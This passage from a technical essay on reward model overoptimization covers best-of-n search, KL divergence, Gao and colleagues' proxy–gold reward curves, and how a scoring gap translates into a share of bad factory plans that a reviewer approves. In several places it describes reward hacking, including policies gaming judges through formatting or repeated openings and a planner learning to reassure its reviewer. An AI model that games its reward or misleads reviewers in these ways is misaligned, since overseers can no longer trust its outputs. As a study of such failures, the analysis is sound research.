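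Revision raises a similar difficulty because twenty revisions of one draft are not equivalent to twenty independent drafts. Each version starts from the last, so the planner can reach plans it would almost never write in one attempt. The score may also become less reliable as revision continues. Earlier work cited by Wang and colleagues found that when one model both writes and evaluates, its evaluations drift from human judgement. A planner that revises until it rates its own plan highly enough may therefore report steady progress that would not appear in a separate score.

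For a planner trained on past approvals, *n* can be 1 even though nearly all the optimization happened in training. KL reflects that optimization only if the company keeps measuring from the same base policy. Suppose it retrains the planner four times, and each version is one nat from the version before. Gao and colleagues assume that the square root of KL adds up over repeated rounds of training, because of how KL grew in their experiments. On that assumption, the fourth version is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = 16 nats from the original, compared with 4 nats if the KL values themselves are added.

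### Equivalent n

A forecaster may still want a single number for comparing such a planner with best-of-*n* experiments. One option is an equivalent *n*, the number of drafts best-of-*n* would need from the base policy to match the planner's average proxy reward.

To find the equivalent *n*, the forecaster draws many drafts from the base policy for each project, scores them with a reward model, and computes the average top score for each *n*. One batch is enough for every *n* up to its size, because OpenAI's method averages over all possible subsets of the batch. The forecaster then scores the planner's submissions with the same reward model and finds the *n* whose average top score matches theirs. If scores are normally distributed, a planner whose single submission averages 2.5 standard deviations above the base policy's mean has an equivalent *n* of about 100.

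Matching on KL instead would give a different answer. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall, and that best-of-*n* would need about 60,000 drafts to reach 10 nats. Since reinforcement learning gets less reward per nat, its proxy reward at that point probably corresponds to far fewer drafts. Matching on proxy reward is better for forecasting how far a score overstates quality, because the two methods' curves are more alike on that scale.

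Using an equivalent *n* assumes that two planners with the same proxy reward also have similar gold reward. This was only roughly true in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Early in reinforcement learning, an equivalent *n* would have understated the gap between proxy and gold reward.

The assumption can also fail because training raises the score in ways that selection doesn't. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, the policy learned to format its answers more heavily, and formatting accounted for 35% of the growth in the proxy–gold gap by the end of training. Best-of-*n* with up to 256 drafts showed no such contribution. Two planners can thus have the same score for different reasons, and a reviewer who notices how one raised its score may miss how the other did.

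Large values of an equivalent *n* are unreliable too. Around *n* = 1,000, an extra 0.2 standard deviations of score doubles the equivalent *n*. A planner that averages five standard deviations above the base policy has an equivalent *n* of about two million. Nobody is likely to score that many drafts for each project, so the forecaster has to extrapolate the proxy reward of best-of-*n*. Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for this reward. Their fits predicted too little of it at high KL, and underpredicting it makes the equivalent *n* too large.

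Equivalent *n* fails most seriously for planners that learned from human approvals. Such a planner optimizes for the reviewer, but equivalent *n* measures how well it satisfies the reward model. If the planner has learned to reassure the reviewer in ways the reward model ignores, its equivalent *n* will be low no matter how much it has optimized.

### Which measure to report

For best-of-*n* with a fixed planner, *n* is enough if the company also states how it selects among the drafts and how many are near-copies. KL is most useful for following one planner through one kind of training. Gao and colleagues found clean trends in that setting, and developers can also use KL to limit how far training goes. Proxy reward is the best measure for comparing different planners or applying one planner's forecast to another. The forecaster should state it in standard deviations of the base policy's scores,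 using the same reward model throughout.

An equivalent *n* is a convenient way to express that proxy reward, but it should not go into the formula for the probability that at least one bad plan passes. That formula needs the number of separate opportunities the reviewer has to make a mistake. A trained planner that submits one plan gives the reviewer one opportunity, even if its equivalent *n* is a thousand. Training changes the probability that the plan is bad and the probability that the reviewer approves it if it is.

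## Reading the curves of proxy and gold reward

Once the forecaster knows how much a planner has searched, they need to find how far proxy and gold reward have separated. Gao and colleagues fitted the first formulas for this. Each formula gives average gold reward from the amount of search and two constants. A forecaster can estimate the constants at low search and extend the curve, as long as the curve keeps its shape.

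### The original experiment

The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained language models to follow instructions. A policy, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, generated pairs of answers to a broad range of prompts. The gold model scored both answers, and the higher-scoring one was labeled as preferred, however small the difference. This produced 100,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues held back 10% of them for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

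So that the models' scores could be compared, each model's scale was shifted to give the base policy an average of zero, and the gold scores were scaled to a variance of one. Each proxy was also rescaled so that its score differences predicted the gold model's preferences as well as possible. A gold reward of 1 is therefore one standard deviation of gold scores above the base policy's average.

The published curves average over many prompts, and the results for single prompts are much less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a 12-million-parameter proxy selected "A sponge" from 10 drafts, which had a gold reward of 0.48. With 100 to 1,000 drafts, it selected an answer about tornadoes, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. With 30,000 drafts, it selected one about potholes, with a gold reward of 0.55. A curve fitted to averages can't predict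 how search will affect one particular factory plan.

### Two formulas for gold reward

Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. For best-of-*n*, the average gold reward is

*R* = *d*(*a* − *bd*),

and for reinforcement learning it is

*R* = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*).

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the reward model and its training data, and their values differ between the two formulas. Roughly, *a* determines how fast gold reward rises at first, and *b* determines how soon it starts to fall.

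Gao and colleagues chose these forms by trying several on their data, so the best evidence for them is a prediction made in advance. They settled on the best-of-*n* formula with data up to *n* = 1,000, then ran an experiment up to *n* = 60,000, and the formula extrapolated well. Sixty times as many drafts increases *d* by only 30%, from 2.43 to 3.16, so the extrapolation is less distant than the increase in *n* suggests.

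The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at *d* = 0, so it probably fails for very light optimization. Replacing log *d* with log(1 + *d*) makes the slope finite, but that version extrapolated substantially worse. Replacing the logarithm with a power of *d* required a third constant, and the best-fitting powers were so small that the curve was nearly logarithmic anyway.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) applied the same reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. They trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold measure. Quality again rose and then fell as KL grew, so overoptimization occurred even without a separate reward model. When the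 limits on KL were loose, the policies often performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in *d*, the shape of the best-of-*n* formula, fitted about as well. The evidence for a rise and fall is therefore much stronger than the evidence for either exact formula.

### Finding the peak

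For best-of-*n*, the slope of the curve is *a* − 2*bd*. Setting it to zero puts the peak at *d* = *a*/(2*b*), where the gold reward is *a*²/(4*b*). The curve returns to zero at *d* = *a*/*b*. This is twice the *d* of the peak and so four times its KL. (One caption in Gao and colleagues gives *a*/(2*b*) as the maximum gold reward, but that is where the maximum occurs.)

For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gold reward curve is *a* − *b* log *d* − *b*. The gold reward peaks at *d* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1), where it equals *b* exp(*a*/*b* − 1). It returns to zero at *d* = exp(*a*/*b*), where the KL is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

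In a hypothetical example, a best-of-*n* curve with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25 peaks at *d* = 2, or 4 nats, which corresponds to about 147 drafts. The gain falls back to zero at 16 nats, or about 24 million drafts. The example also assumes that the proxy reward is 1.3*d*.

| Drafts | KL (nats) | *d* | Gold reward | Proxy reward | Proxy–gold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.04 | 0.40 |
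| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 1.54 | 0.71 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.60 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 3.16 | 2.21 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 4.11 | 3.45 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 | 5.20 | 5.20 |

The gold curve is very flat near its peak. Between 10 and 1,000 drafts, gold reward stays between 0.83 and 1.00 while the gap between proxy and gold reward triples. A company that checked only the average quality of its selected plans would see little change, even though the scores had become much less trustworthy.

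The gold reward curve is flat near its peak, so the peak is hard to locate, but missing it slightly loses little gold reward. If the forecaster underestimates *b* by 10%, the predicted peak moves from 147 drafts to about 380. Stopping at 380 loses only about 1% of the gold reward available at the true peak, although the gap between proxy and gold reward is larger there.

The peak's location is even less certain in reinforcement learning because it depends exponentially on *a*/*b*. With *a* = 1, lowering *b* from 0.5 to 0.45 moves the peak from 7.4 to 11.5 nats.

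### Why gold reward falls behind

Gao and colleagues interpret the two constants using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's taxonomy of Goodhart effects. Regressional Goodhart is the effect of random noise in the score. In the earlier noisy-score example, it slowed the rise of gold reward without reversing it. Gao and colleagues equate this effect with the difference between the slope of the proxy reward and *a*. In the example, it contributes (1.3 − 1)*d* = 0.3*d* to the gap.

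Extremal Goodhart occurs when search reaches outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on, where its score is less reliable. They expect this to account for most of the *b* term, which contributes 0.25*d*² in the example. With 10 drafts, the two parts of the gap are nearly equal, at 0.36 and 0.35. With 60,000 drafts, they are 0.95 and 2.50, so nearly three quarters of the gap comes from the *b* term.

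The fits don't test this interpretation. A reward model may also favour a feature that accompanies quality without causing it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but lengthening an answer doesn't necessarily make it more informative. Gao and colleagues call this causal Goodhart and expect it to look like the regressional effect in their data.

The distinction affects what the company can do about each part of the gap. Suppose it periodically collects fresh comparisons and trains a new reward model, so that it covers the distance *d* in *k* equal rounds. If *a* and *b* stay the same in each round and the distances add, the formula for reinforcement learning becomes

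*R* = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d* + *b* log *k*).

Retraining then adds *bd* log *k* to gold reward and leaves the *a* term unchanged. Fresh labels would help with unfamiliar plans but not with ordinary noise. The formula can't hold for arbitrarily large *k*, since gold reward would then increase without limit. Gao and colleagues had not tested the formula.

Calculating the gap also requires a value for proxy reward, and the straight line in the example is too simple because the measured proxy reward for best-of-*n* was slightly concave in *d*. The fits that underpredict proxy reward at high KL, and so make an equivalent *n* too large, would also make the forecast gap too small. Measuring proxy reward needs no human labels. A company can therefore avoid this problem up to the largest *n* it can run by scoring that many drafts and recording the top score, so that only the gold curve has to come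 from a formula.

### What changes the curve

Larger proxies had higher gold curves. In best-of-*n*, both constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. In reinforcement learning, *a* was nearly the same for every size and *b* fell as the proxy grew. Gao and colleagues could therefore predict the peak for a proxy of a given size. They interpreted the fall in *b* as a sign that larger reward models are more robust to unfamiliar outputs.

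More training data also raised gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but the constants followed no clean trend. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of all sizes did little better than chance. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave the same gold reward as one pass, while one pass over 8,000 did substantially better. This suggests that if a company's reviewers have judged only a few hundred factory plans, a reward model trained on those judgements alone could be close to useless, though a modern model might need fewer comparisons.

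Developers often try to limit overoptimization by subtracting a KL penalty from the reward during reinforcement learning. In this experiment, the penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL but not the gold reward, which widened the gap between them. It affected gold reward the same way as stopping training early. This is consistent with the plateau that Wang and colleagues attributed to a KL penalty, since a policy that stops moving away from its starting point may never reach the KL at which gold reward falls. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend heavily on training settings.

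They also suggested, on weak evidence, that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. If this were true, a forecaster could predict overoptimization from the held-out loss, but later results make the claim doubtful.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied language models that read two stories and write which is better. They trained judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on the verdicts of a 32-billion-parameter gold judge, then used each trained judge's preferences to train a policy to write stories. Larger judges generally produced policies that the gold judge rated higher, even when the trained judge was already bigger than the policy. This agrees with the older results on proxy size.

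However, a judge's accuracy on held-out pairs poorly predicted the quality of the policy it trained. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold judge more often than judges that answered immediately, but the immediate judges trained the policy with the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. In a separate test, a judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%.

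The gold judge also answered without reasoning, which may have favoured other judges that did the same. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different model to compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the story from the policy trained by an immediate-answer judge in 42 pairs, too close to half to confirm the advantage. The gold judge's possible bias is harder to use as an explanation for the comparison of early and late versions, because both versions reasoned. A forecaster should therefore measure the curve for the reward model in use, at least for small amounts of search, instead of inferring it from held-out accuracy.

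### How the number of comparisons limits the gain

Aouad and colleagues found the clean trend with data that earlier work lacked. If *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and *K* is the KL divergence that the policy may use, the largest achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*).

The smaller of log *M* and *K* sets the limit. The bound from *K* is the familiar σ√(2*K*), where σ is the standard deviation of gold reward. The bound from *M* has a short proof.

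Imagine a huge collection of possible plans whose true values are independent draws from a normal distribution. For any one project, only a fraction *q* of them are relevant. *M* comparisons mention at most 2*M* plans. They carry no information about any other plan, so choosing one of the others gains nothing on average. The planner can therefore do no better than to pick the best of the relevant plans that appear in the comparisons, and there are about 2*qM* of these at most. The best of *m* normal draws is on average no more than σ√(2 log *m*) above the mean. Treated carefully, this argument gives

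gain ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2*qM*)).

The limit applies to every method of using the comparisons, including a perfectly trained reward model of any size.

The proof shows that the limit is nearly achievable by comparing every pair among about √(2*M*) plans, which uses about *M* comparisons. If the labels are accurate, this reveals the full ranking, and the planner can pick the top relevant plan. With many comparisons, the gain is then about σ√(2 log(*q*√(2*M*))), which is smaller than the upper limit by a factor of about √2 because the logarithm of √*M* is half that of *M*. When labels are noisy, ranking the plans by the share of comparisons they win gives the same growth but needs more comparisons to average out the noise.

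Collecting more comparisons raises the limit only slowly. Squaring *M* doubles log *M*, which raises the limit by about 41% (a factor of √2). With *q* = 0.5, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million raises it from 4.3σ to 6.1σ. The increase is larger if few of the compared plans are relevant. With *q* = 0.01, the same extra data raises the limit from 3.3σ to 5.4σ, or 65%. Comparisons of plans for similar factories would therefore give a higher limit than the same number from unrelated projects.

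Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then ran best-of-*n* with up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each amount of data, they recorded the highest average gold reward at any *n*. A straight line in √log *M* explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks when the labels were noiseless, and about 95% to 96% when they were noisy.

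That is strong evidence that the gain grows very slowly with data, but weaker evidence that it follows √log *M*. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation and plain log *M* explained 99.0%. With noisy labels, log *M* did slightly better. √log *M* had a statistically significant advantage with the two larger proxies and noiseless labels. The fitted lines include a constant, so the 41% applies to the theoretical limit and to the part of the fitted gain that depends on *M*, but not to the whole fitted gain.

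The law also suggests how much search is useful for a given dataset, since further search can't raise the limit once *K* reaches about log(*qM*). The KL of best-of-*n* is close to log *n* − 1, so the useful number of drafts should grow roughly in proportion to *M*, the number of comparisons. The theory doesn't determine the constant precisely, and the reported fits concern the height of the peak rather than its location, so it would be unwise to use the formula to choose a safe number of drafts.

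The theory also doesn't predict how much the chosen plan is overrated. Its proxy is the best possible estimate of each plan's value given the comparisons. With such a proxy, average proxy reward equals average gold reward for any policy that uses only that data, and gold reward levels off without falling. Real reward models fall short of this ideal. For the factory, the law can help the company decide whether to pay for more comparisons, but the company still needs measured curves to estimate the gap between proxy and gold reward.

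### Which gap the curves measure

The curves of Gao and colleagues measure how far a reward model departs from its labeller, but not the labeller's own mistakes. For example, the riddle's intended answer is a sponge, but the gold model gave the pothole answer a higher score, 0.55 against 0.48. On the curve for this prompt, the selection from 30,000 drafts therefore counts as an improvement on the selection from 10, although a person who knew the intended answer would disagree.

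According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy because human preferences are too complex for a network of finite size to capture, and a large gold model simulates this.

The setup in this 2023 paper represents a labeller who understands more than the reward model, rather than a reviewer who understands less than the planner.

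Recent experiments use stronger gold measures but have the same limitation. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores answers against lists of criteria. Its gold measure counts a criterion as met only if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all agree. Each model agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with one another, but the paper calls the panel a stronger reference, not ground truth.

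*Rubric Dropout* (2026) argues that a fixed bias in the gold judge can't make gold reward fall while proxy reward rises, because it shifts the judge's whole curve by a constant. A fall is therefore informative even if the gold judge is generous or harsh. But this doesn't rule out a bias that grows as the policy changes. If the policy learns a style that fools both judges, both curves rise and the policy appears to have improved. In one of Raychev and colleagues' settings, 94% of the stories from a policy at its peak gold rating began with the same line. The gold judge compared stories individually, so its ratings gave little sign of the repetition.

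Human ratings in Stiennon and colleagues' study also rose and then fell, so the effect isn't an artefact of using one model to judge another. Their most heavily optimized policy, about 250 nats from its starting point, wrote summaries that still conveyed the rough gist of the posts but were long and plainly bad. Its summary of a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby".

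Labellers also judged summaries from best-of-*n* and reinforcement learning to be of similar quality at the same average proxy reward, so proxy reward is a reasonable scale for comparing the two methods. Human judgement is an imperfect gold measure, though. Labellers agreed on 71% of pairs from a model that had only imitated human summaries, but on 60% of pairs from a model trained with human feedback. The second figure has a standard error of six points, so the drop may be partly chance. If the drop is real, measuring the curve takes more labels as the outputs improve.

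The labellers in this experiment noticed the bad summaries, which matters for the forecast. They could read the original post, and a summary that misrepresents a short post is easy to catch. When gold reward is a human verdict, a falling curve means that people like the selected outputs less, so a reviewer with the same judgement would reject more of them. Reviewers approve bad plans when they misjudge them as good, and neither the human-rated nor the model-rated curves measure how often that happens.

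A forecaster can still use the curves by treating the proxy reward as how good a plan looks to the reviewer and the gold reward as how good it is. This assumes that search finds a reviewer's mistakes about as fast as it finds those of a reward model. The assumption is more plausible for the linear part of the gap, since any noisy judge overrates some plans by chance and selection favours those plans. The *b* term depends on how the judge handles unfamiliar plans, and people may do this better or worse than reward models. A reviewer who sees a strange factory plan can call the supplier or ask for a soil test, which would lower *b*. But if the plan relies on engineering that the reviewer can't follow, *b* could be higher than for any reward model in these experiments. The forecaster can take the shape of the curve from the experiments, but should estimate *b* from people reviewing similar plans.

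## Converting a reward gap into an error share

The fitted curves give the average gold reward at each amount of search, but the same average is compatible with very different shares of bad plans. In the previous section's example, average gold reward peaked at 1.00 with 147 drafts. If we call a plan bad when its gold reward is below zero, and assume the gold rewards of selected plans are normally distributed around that average, then 2.3% of selected plans are bad at a standard deviation of 0.5. The share rises to 16% at a standard deviation of 1 and 31% at 2.

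### A gap that grows while errors fall

The proxy–gold gap doesn't determine the error share either. In the earlier noisy-score example, a plan's score is its true quality plus independent noise, both standard normal. If a plan counts as bad when its true quality is below zero, half of all drafts are bad. The planner selects the highest-scoring of *n* drafts.

Among plans with score *s*, quality has a normal distribution with mean *s*/2 and variance 1/2. The probability that such a plan is bad is therefore Φ(−*s*/√2), where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. Scores have mean zero and variance 2, so the fraction of drafts scoring below *s* is *u* = Φ(*s*/√2). The normal distribution is symmetric, so the probability that the plan is bad is exactly 1 − *u*. For example, a plan that outscores 90% of drafts is bad 10% of the time. The best of *n* drafts outscores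 a fraction *n*/(*n* + 1) of drafts on average, which gives

error share = 1/(*n* + 1).

The table compares this case with one in which the noise has a standard deviation of 3.

| Drafts | Average gap, noise 1 | Error share, noise 1 | Average gap, noise 3 | Error share, noise 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.09 | 9.1% | 4.38 | 31% |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.0% | 7.14 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.1% | 9.23 | 14% |

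In both cases the gap grows and the error share falls. More noise makes errors more common at any given *n*, but it doesn't make them increase with search.

The gap also depends on how the company scales its scores. With a noise of 1, the best estimate of a plan's quality is half its score. If the company halves every score, the average gap becomes zero at every *n*, but the planner still selects the same plans and the error share remains 1/(*n* + 1).

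The formula from Gao and colleagues behind this example, *s* × *V* / (*V* + *W*), gives only the average quality of plans with score *s*, where *V* is the variance of quality and *W* is the variance of the noise. Calculating an error share also requires the spread around that average. If quality and noise are normally distributed, the variance of quality among plans with the same score is *VW* / (*V* + *W*), whatever the score. A higher score therefore raises average quality without changing the spread, and a smaller share of plans falls below any fixed threshold. If noise is the only problem, more search reduces the error share wherever the company sets the threshold between good and bad plans.

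Repeated review would also help. Averaging nine independent readings cuts the noise from 3 to 1, which lowers the error share with 100 drafts from 20% to 1%. But this works only for errors that differ from one reading to the next. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) studied models that choose the best of 128 of their own answers. Spending more computation on evaluation made the rankings more stable, but incorrect answers still scored above correct ones. Extrapolating the trend, the paper estimates that 91% to 99% of the remaining ranking error would be bias, which more readings of the same kind can't average out.

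### The conversion, step by step

A forecaster can avoid these assumptions by measuring how good and bad plans are distributed across the range of scores. For best-of-*n* with a fixed planner, the procedure is:

1. Define a bad plan by its consequences, before looking at any scores. For the factory, this could be any plan that would leave the company worse off than doing nothing.
2. Draw a large batch of drafts for one project and score them all.
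3. Sort the drafts into bins by score. Investigate a random sample from each bin thoroughly enough to find out which plans are bad.
4. For each *n*, calculate how often the top-scored draft comes from each bin, and multiply by the proportion of bad plans in that bin. The sum is the error share of the selected plan.
5. Repeat this for other projects and average the error shares.
6. Adjust for the reviewer, who may reject the selected plan.

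The fourth step uses a formula from Iyengar. Let *R*ᵦ be the share of drafts in bin *b* or any lower bin. The best of *n* drafts is in bin *b* or lower only if all *n* drafts are, so it falls in bin *b* itself with probability *R*ᵦⁿ − *R*ᵦ₋₁ⁿ. Suppose the factory's drafts look like this:

| Score bin | Share of drafts | Proportion bad | Chance that the best of 10 is here | Chance that the best of 100 is here |
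|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | 50% | 70% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Next 40% | 40% | 20% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Next 9% | 9% | 10% | 55.6% | 36.6% |
| Top 1% | 1% | 40% | 9.6% | 63.4% |

With one draft, 44% of selected plans are bad. With ten drafts, the share falls to 16% (0.001 × 70% + 0.348 × 20% + 0.556 × 10% + 0.096 × 40%). It rises to 29% with 100 drafts and 40% with 1,000. A little search helps because the score is informative over most of its range, but a larger search mostly selects from the top 1% of scores, where the score is least reliable.

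Iyengar proves that the success rate of picking the top-scoring candidate converges to the proportion of good candidates in the highest occupied bin. The error share in the example therefore approaches 40%. If the company instead chose at random among the top 10% of drafts, its error share would be 13% no matter how many drafts the planner wrote.

In the last step, the forecaster applies the earlier error-share formula to the selected plans instead of to all drafts. If the reviewer approves 90% of good plans and 20% of bad ones, the error share of approved plans is 15% with one draft, 4% with ten, 8% with 100 and 13% with 1,000. These figures assume that the reviewer catches a high-scoring bad plan as easily as an ordinary one. If the reviewer shares the score's mistakes and approves 50% of the bad plans that the planner selects, the error share with 1,000 drafts is 27%. The forecaster should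 therefore measure the reviewer's false-positive rate on bad plans that the planner selected.

The proportion of bad plans among the top-scoring drafts matters most for large searches, but it is also the least certain number in the calculation. If the forecaster investigated 1,000 random drafts, only about ten would be from the top 1%. Finding four bad plans among those ten is compatible with a true proportion from about 12% to 74%. A better method is to score far more drafts than anyone could investigate and then label 100 from each score bin. Finding 40 bad plans in 100 narrows the range to about 30% to 50%. But a single top bin doesn't distinguish the best of 1,000 drafts from the best of a million, so a forecast for a million drafts needs labels from much higher in the score range.

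Iyengar tested such forecasts by predicting how often the top-scored patch from a coding agent, out of up to 16 attempts, would resolve a real software issue. The method missed by 3.3 percentage points on average, while a simple power law fitted to early results missed by 1.6. The forecasts were sensitive to the upper tail of the scores, and replacing the measured tail with a normal one turned an overestimate of 5 points into an underestimate of 7. Pooling scores across software issues also made the score look better at separating good patches from bad ones than it was within any one issue, because easier issues had higher scores overall. So the procedure is useful for deciding what to measure, but it does not yet guarantee a better forecast than extending the observed error shares.

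The base policy's bins no longer apply to a planner trained by reinforcement learning, because training changes which plans the planner writes and which bad plans score highly. The forecaster has to label submissions from several stages of training and extrapolate from their error shares.

### When errors rise with search

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a comparison between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. If the planner writes *n* drafts and a proportion *p* are good, the comparison is between the highest-scoring of about *np* good drafts and the highest-scoring of about *n*(1 − *p*) bad ones. When *n* is small, the result depends on the typical scores in each group. When *n* is large, both top scores come from the extreme upper tails, and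 the selected draft comes from the group with the heavier tail.

The effect of going from one draft to two is easy to work out. If both drafts are good or both are bad, the score makes no difference. If there is one of each, a random choice would be right half the time, so the score helps only if a good draft outscores a bad one more than half the time. With normal scores, this means that good drafts must have the higher average. For very large *n*, the group with the larger standard deviation wins, whatever the averages (if the standard deviations are equal, the higher average wins). Combining the two conditions gives four phases:

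| Effect of more search on accuracy | Higher average score | More variable scores | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improves throughout | Correct | Correct | 18% |
| Improves, then worsens | Correct | Incorrect | 71% |
| Worsens, then improves | Incorrect | Correct | 1% |
| Worsens throughout | Incorrect | Incorrect | 10% |

The last column comes from their data on 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 answers to each problem. The problems covered mathematics, formal proofs and programming, and six reward models scored the answers.

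Even when accuracy keeps improving with more search, an imperfect score slows the improvement. If half of all drafts are good, a search over ten drafts with a perfect score picks a bad one only when all ten are bad, or once in 1,024 searches. With the noisy score in the earlier example, it picks a bad one once in 11. Yano and colleagues show that the error share falls roughly as a power of *n* with normally distributed scores, but exponentially with a perfect score.

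For the phase in which accuracy improves and then worsens, they estimate where bad answers catch up. The best of *n* normal draws is roughly √(2 log *n*) standard deviations above the mean. Setting the two best scores equal and solving for *n* gives

*n*\* = exp( (mean gap)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) ).

If the standard deviations differ by 0.5, a mean gap of 1.5 gives *n*\* = exp(4.5), or about 90 drafts, and a mean gap of 2 gives exp(8), or about 2,980. *n*\* is just as sensitive to the difference between the standard deviations. With a mean gap of 1.5, *n*\* falls to 41 if that difference is 0.55 and rises to 259 if it is 0.45.

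*n*\* is only a rough guide to the error share. Suppose half of all drafts are good, and that scores have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1 for good drafts, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for bad ones. Then *n*\* is about 90. The last column gives the average gold reward if every good plan is worth 1 and every bad plan is worth −1.

| Drafts | Error share | Average gold reward |
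|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 10 | 24% | 0.52 |
| 100 | 31% | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 49% | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 72% | −0.45 |

The error share is lowest at around 11 drafts, well before *n*\*, and the selected plan does not become as likely to be bad as good until around 1,000 drafts. The formula is inaccurate here because √(2 log *n*) overstates how high the best draft scores, giving 3 standard deviations at *n* = 90 when the true average is about 2.5. Yano and colleagues describe *n*\* as a leading-order estimate of the crossover, not the exact best number of answers, though it agreed well with the best number in their simulations.

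In this example, gold reward shows the familiar rise and fall. The error share here is (1 − gold reward)/2, but this conversion works only because all good plans have the same gold reward and all bad plans share a single lower one.

The 71% does not mean that search was harmful on 71% of the problems. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, one reward model's scores averaged 11 for correct answers and 5.7 for incorrect ones, with variances of 22 and 28. Scores for incorrect answers varied more, but the formula gives an *n*\* of nearly 10¹⁷, far beyond any practical search. Another reward model's averages for the same problems were −2.8 and −4, with variances of 0.49 and 1.4, which give an *n*\* of about 22.

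Variance can also mislead, because it counts unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones. On those grade-school problems, the scores of incorrect answers were skewed to the left under all six reward models. Part of their larger variance therefore came from answers with very low scores, which do not make best-of-*n* more likely to select a wrong answer. A forecaster should compare the upper tails directly, as the binned procedure does.

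Across all the pairs, accuracy rose with search. With one reward model, it rose from 33% at 32 answers to 39% at 8,192. Among the cases where selection eventually failed, accuracy fell from 16% to 5% over the same range. Because these cases were picked for their failure, the size of the drop is weak evidence of what would happen on a new problem. But they show that average accuracy can rise even if, in some cases, a large search almost always selects a wrong answer.

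### Rare, large errors

In the normal model, a very high score usually reflects both good quality and favourable noise, because an extreme value of either one is rare. A normal draw that is at least four standard deviations above the mean has less than a 1% chance of being at least five above. The noise could instead have a heavy tail, which Kwa and colleagues define as one that shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If the noise has such a tail and quality doesn't, a draft's extreme score most likely comes from one enormous error.

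They prove that if noise is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of plans above a score threshold returns to the average of all drafts as the threshold rises. (The proof uses a slightly stricter definition of heavy tails.) The error share then returns to its value for a single draft, which is 50% if half of all drafts are bad. It can go to 100% in Yano and colleagues' model, but not here, because noise that is independent of quality is as likely to raise a good plan's score as a bad plan's. If the noise has a tail lighter than an exponential and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of plans above the threshold grows without bound.

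Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think it probably fails in practice. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an essay about the same result, gives an example in which quality has a standard normal distribution. The reviewer judges plans of ordinary quality, between −1 and 1, with a normal error of variance 4, and judges all other plans perfectly. The errors average zero at every level of quality and have light tails, but the highest scores still go to ordinary plans with large positive errors. As search grows, the average quality of the selected plan approaches 1. (The essay suggests a limit of 0, but the ordinary plans with very high scores are mostly those with quality near 1.) The error share therefore falls towards zero if the company counts plans below 0 as bad, but approaches 100% if it counts plans below 1 as bad. The company has to define a bad plan before it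 can forecast the error share.

Kwa and colleagues' evidence that reward models have light tails is only partly reassuring. In one test, the scores of 16,000 texts from a chat model looked approximately normal. A sample of that size would probably miss an error that occurs once in a million texts, but a planner that searches millions of drafts could find it.

### Why average accuracy predicts little

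Companies often describe a reviewer or reward model by its accuracy, the proportion of pairs of outputs that it ranks correctly. If independent normal noise were the only source of error, accuracy would be enough. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, derive the relation between accuracy and overoptimization for this case and solve it numerically. It also has a short exact form. If *A* is the accuracy, the fraction of a high score that reflects real quality is

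sin²(π(*A* − ½)).

At 75% accuracy, half of a high score is real, as in the 1/(*n* + 1) example. At 60%, only about a tenth is real, close to the case with a noise of 3.

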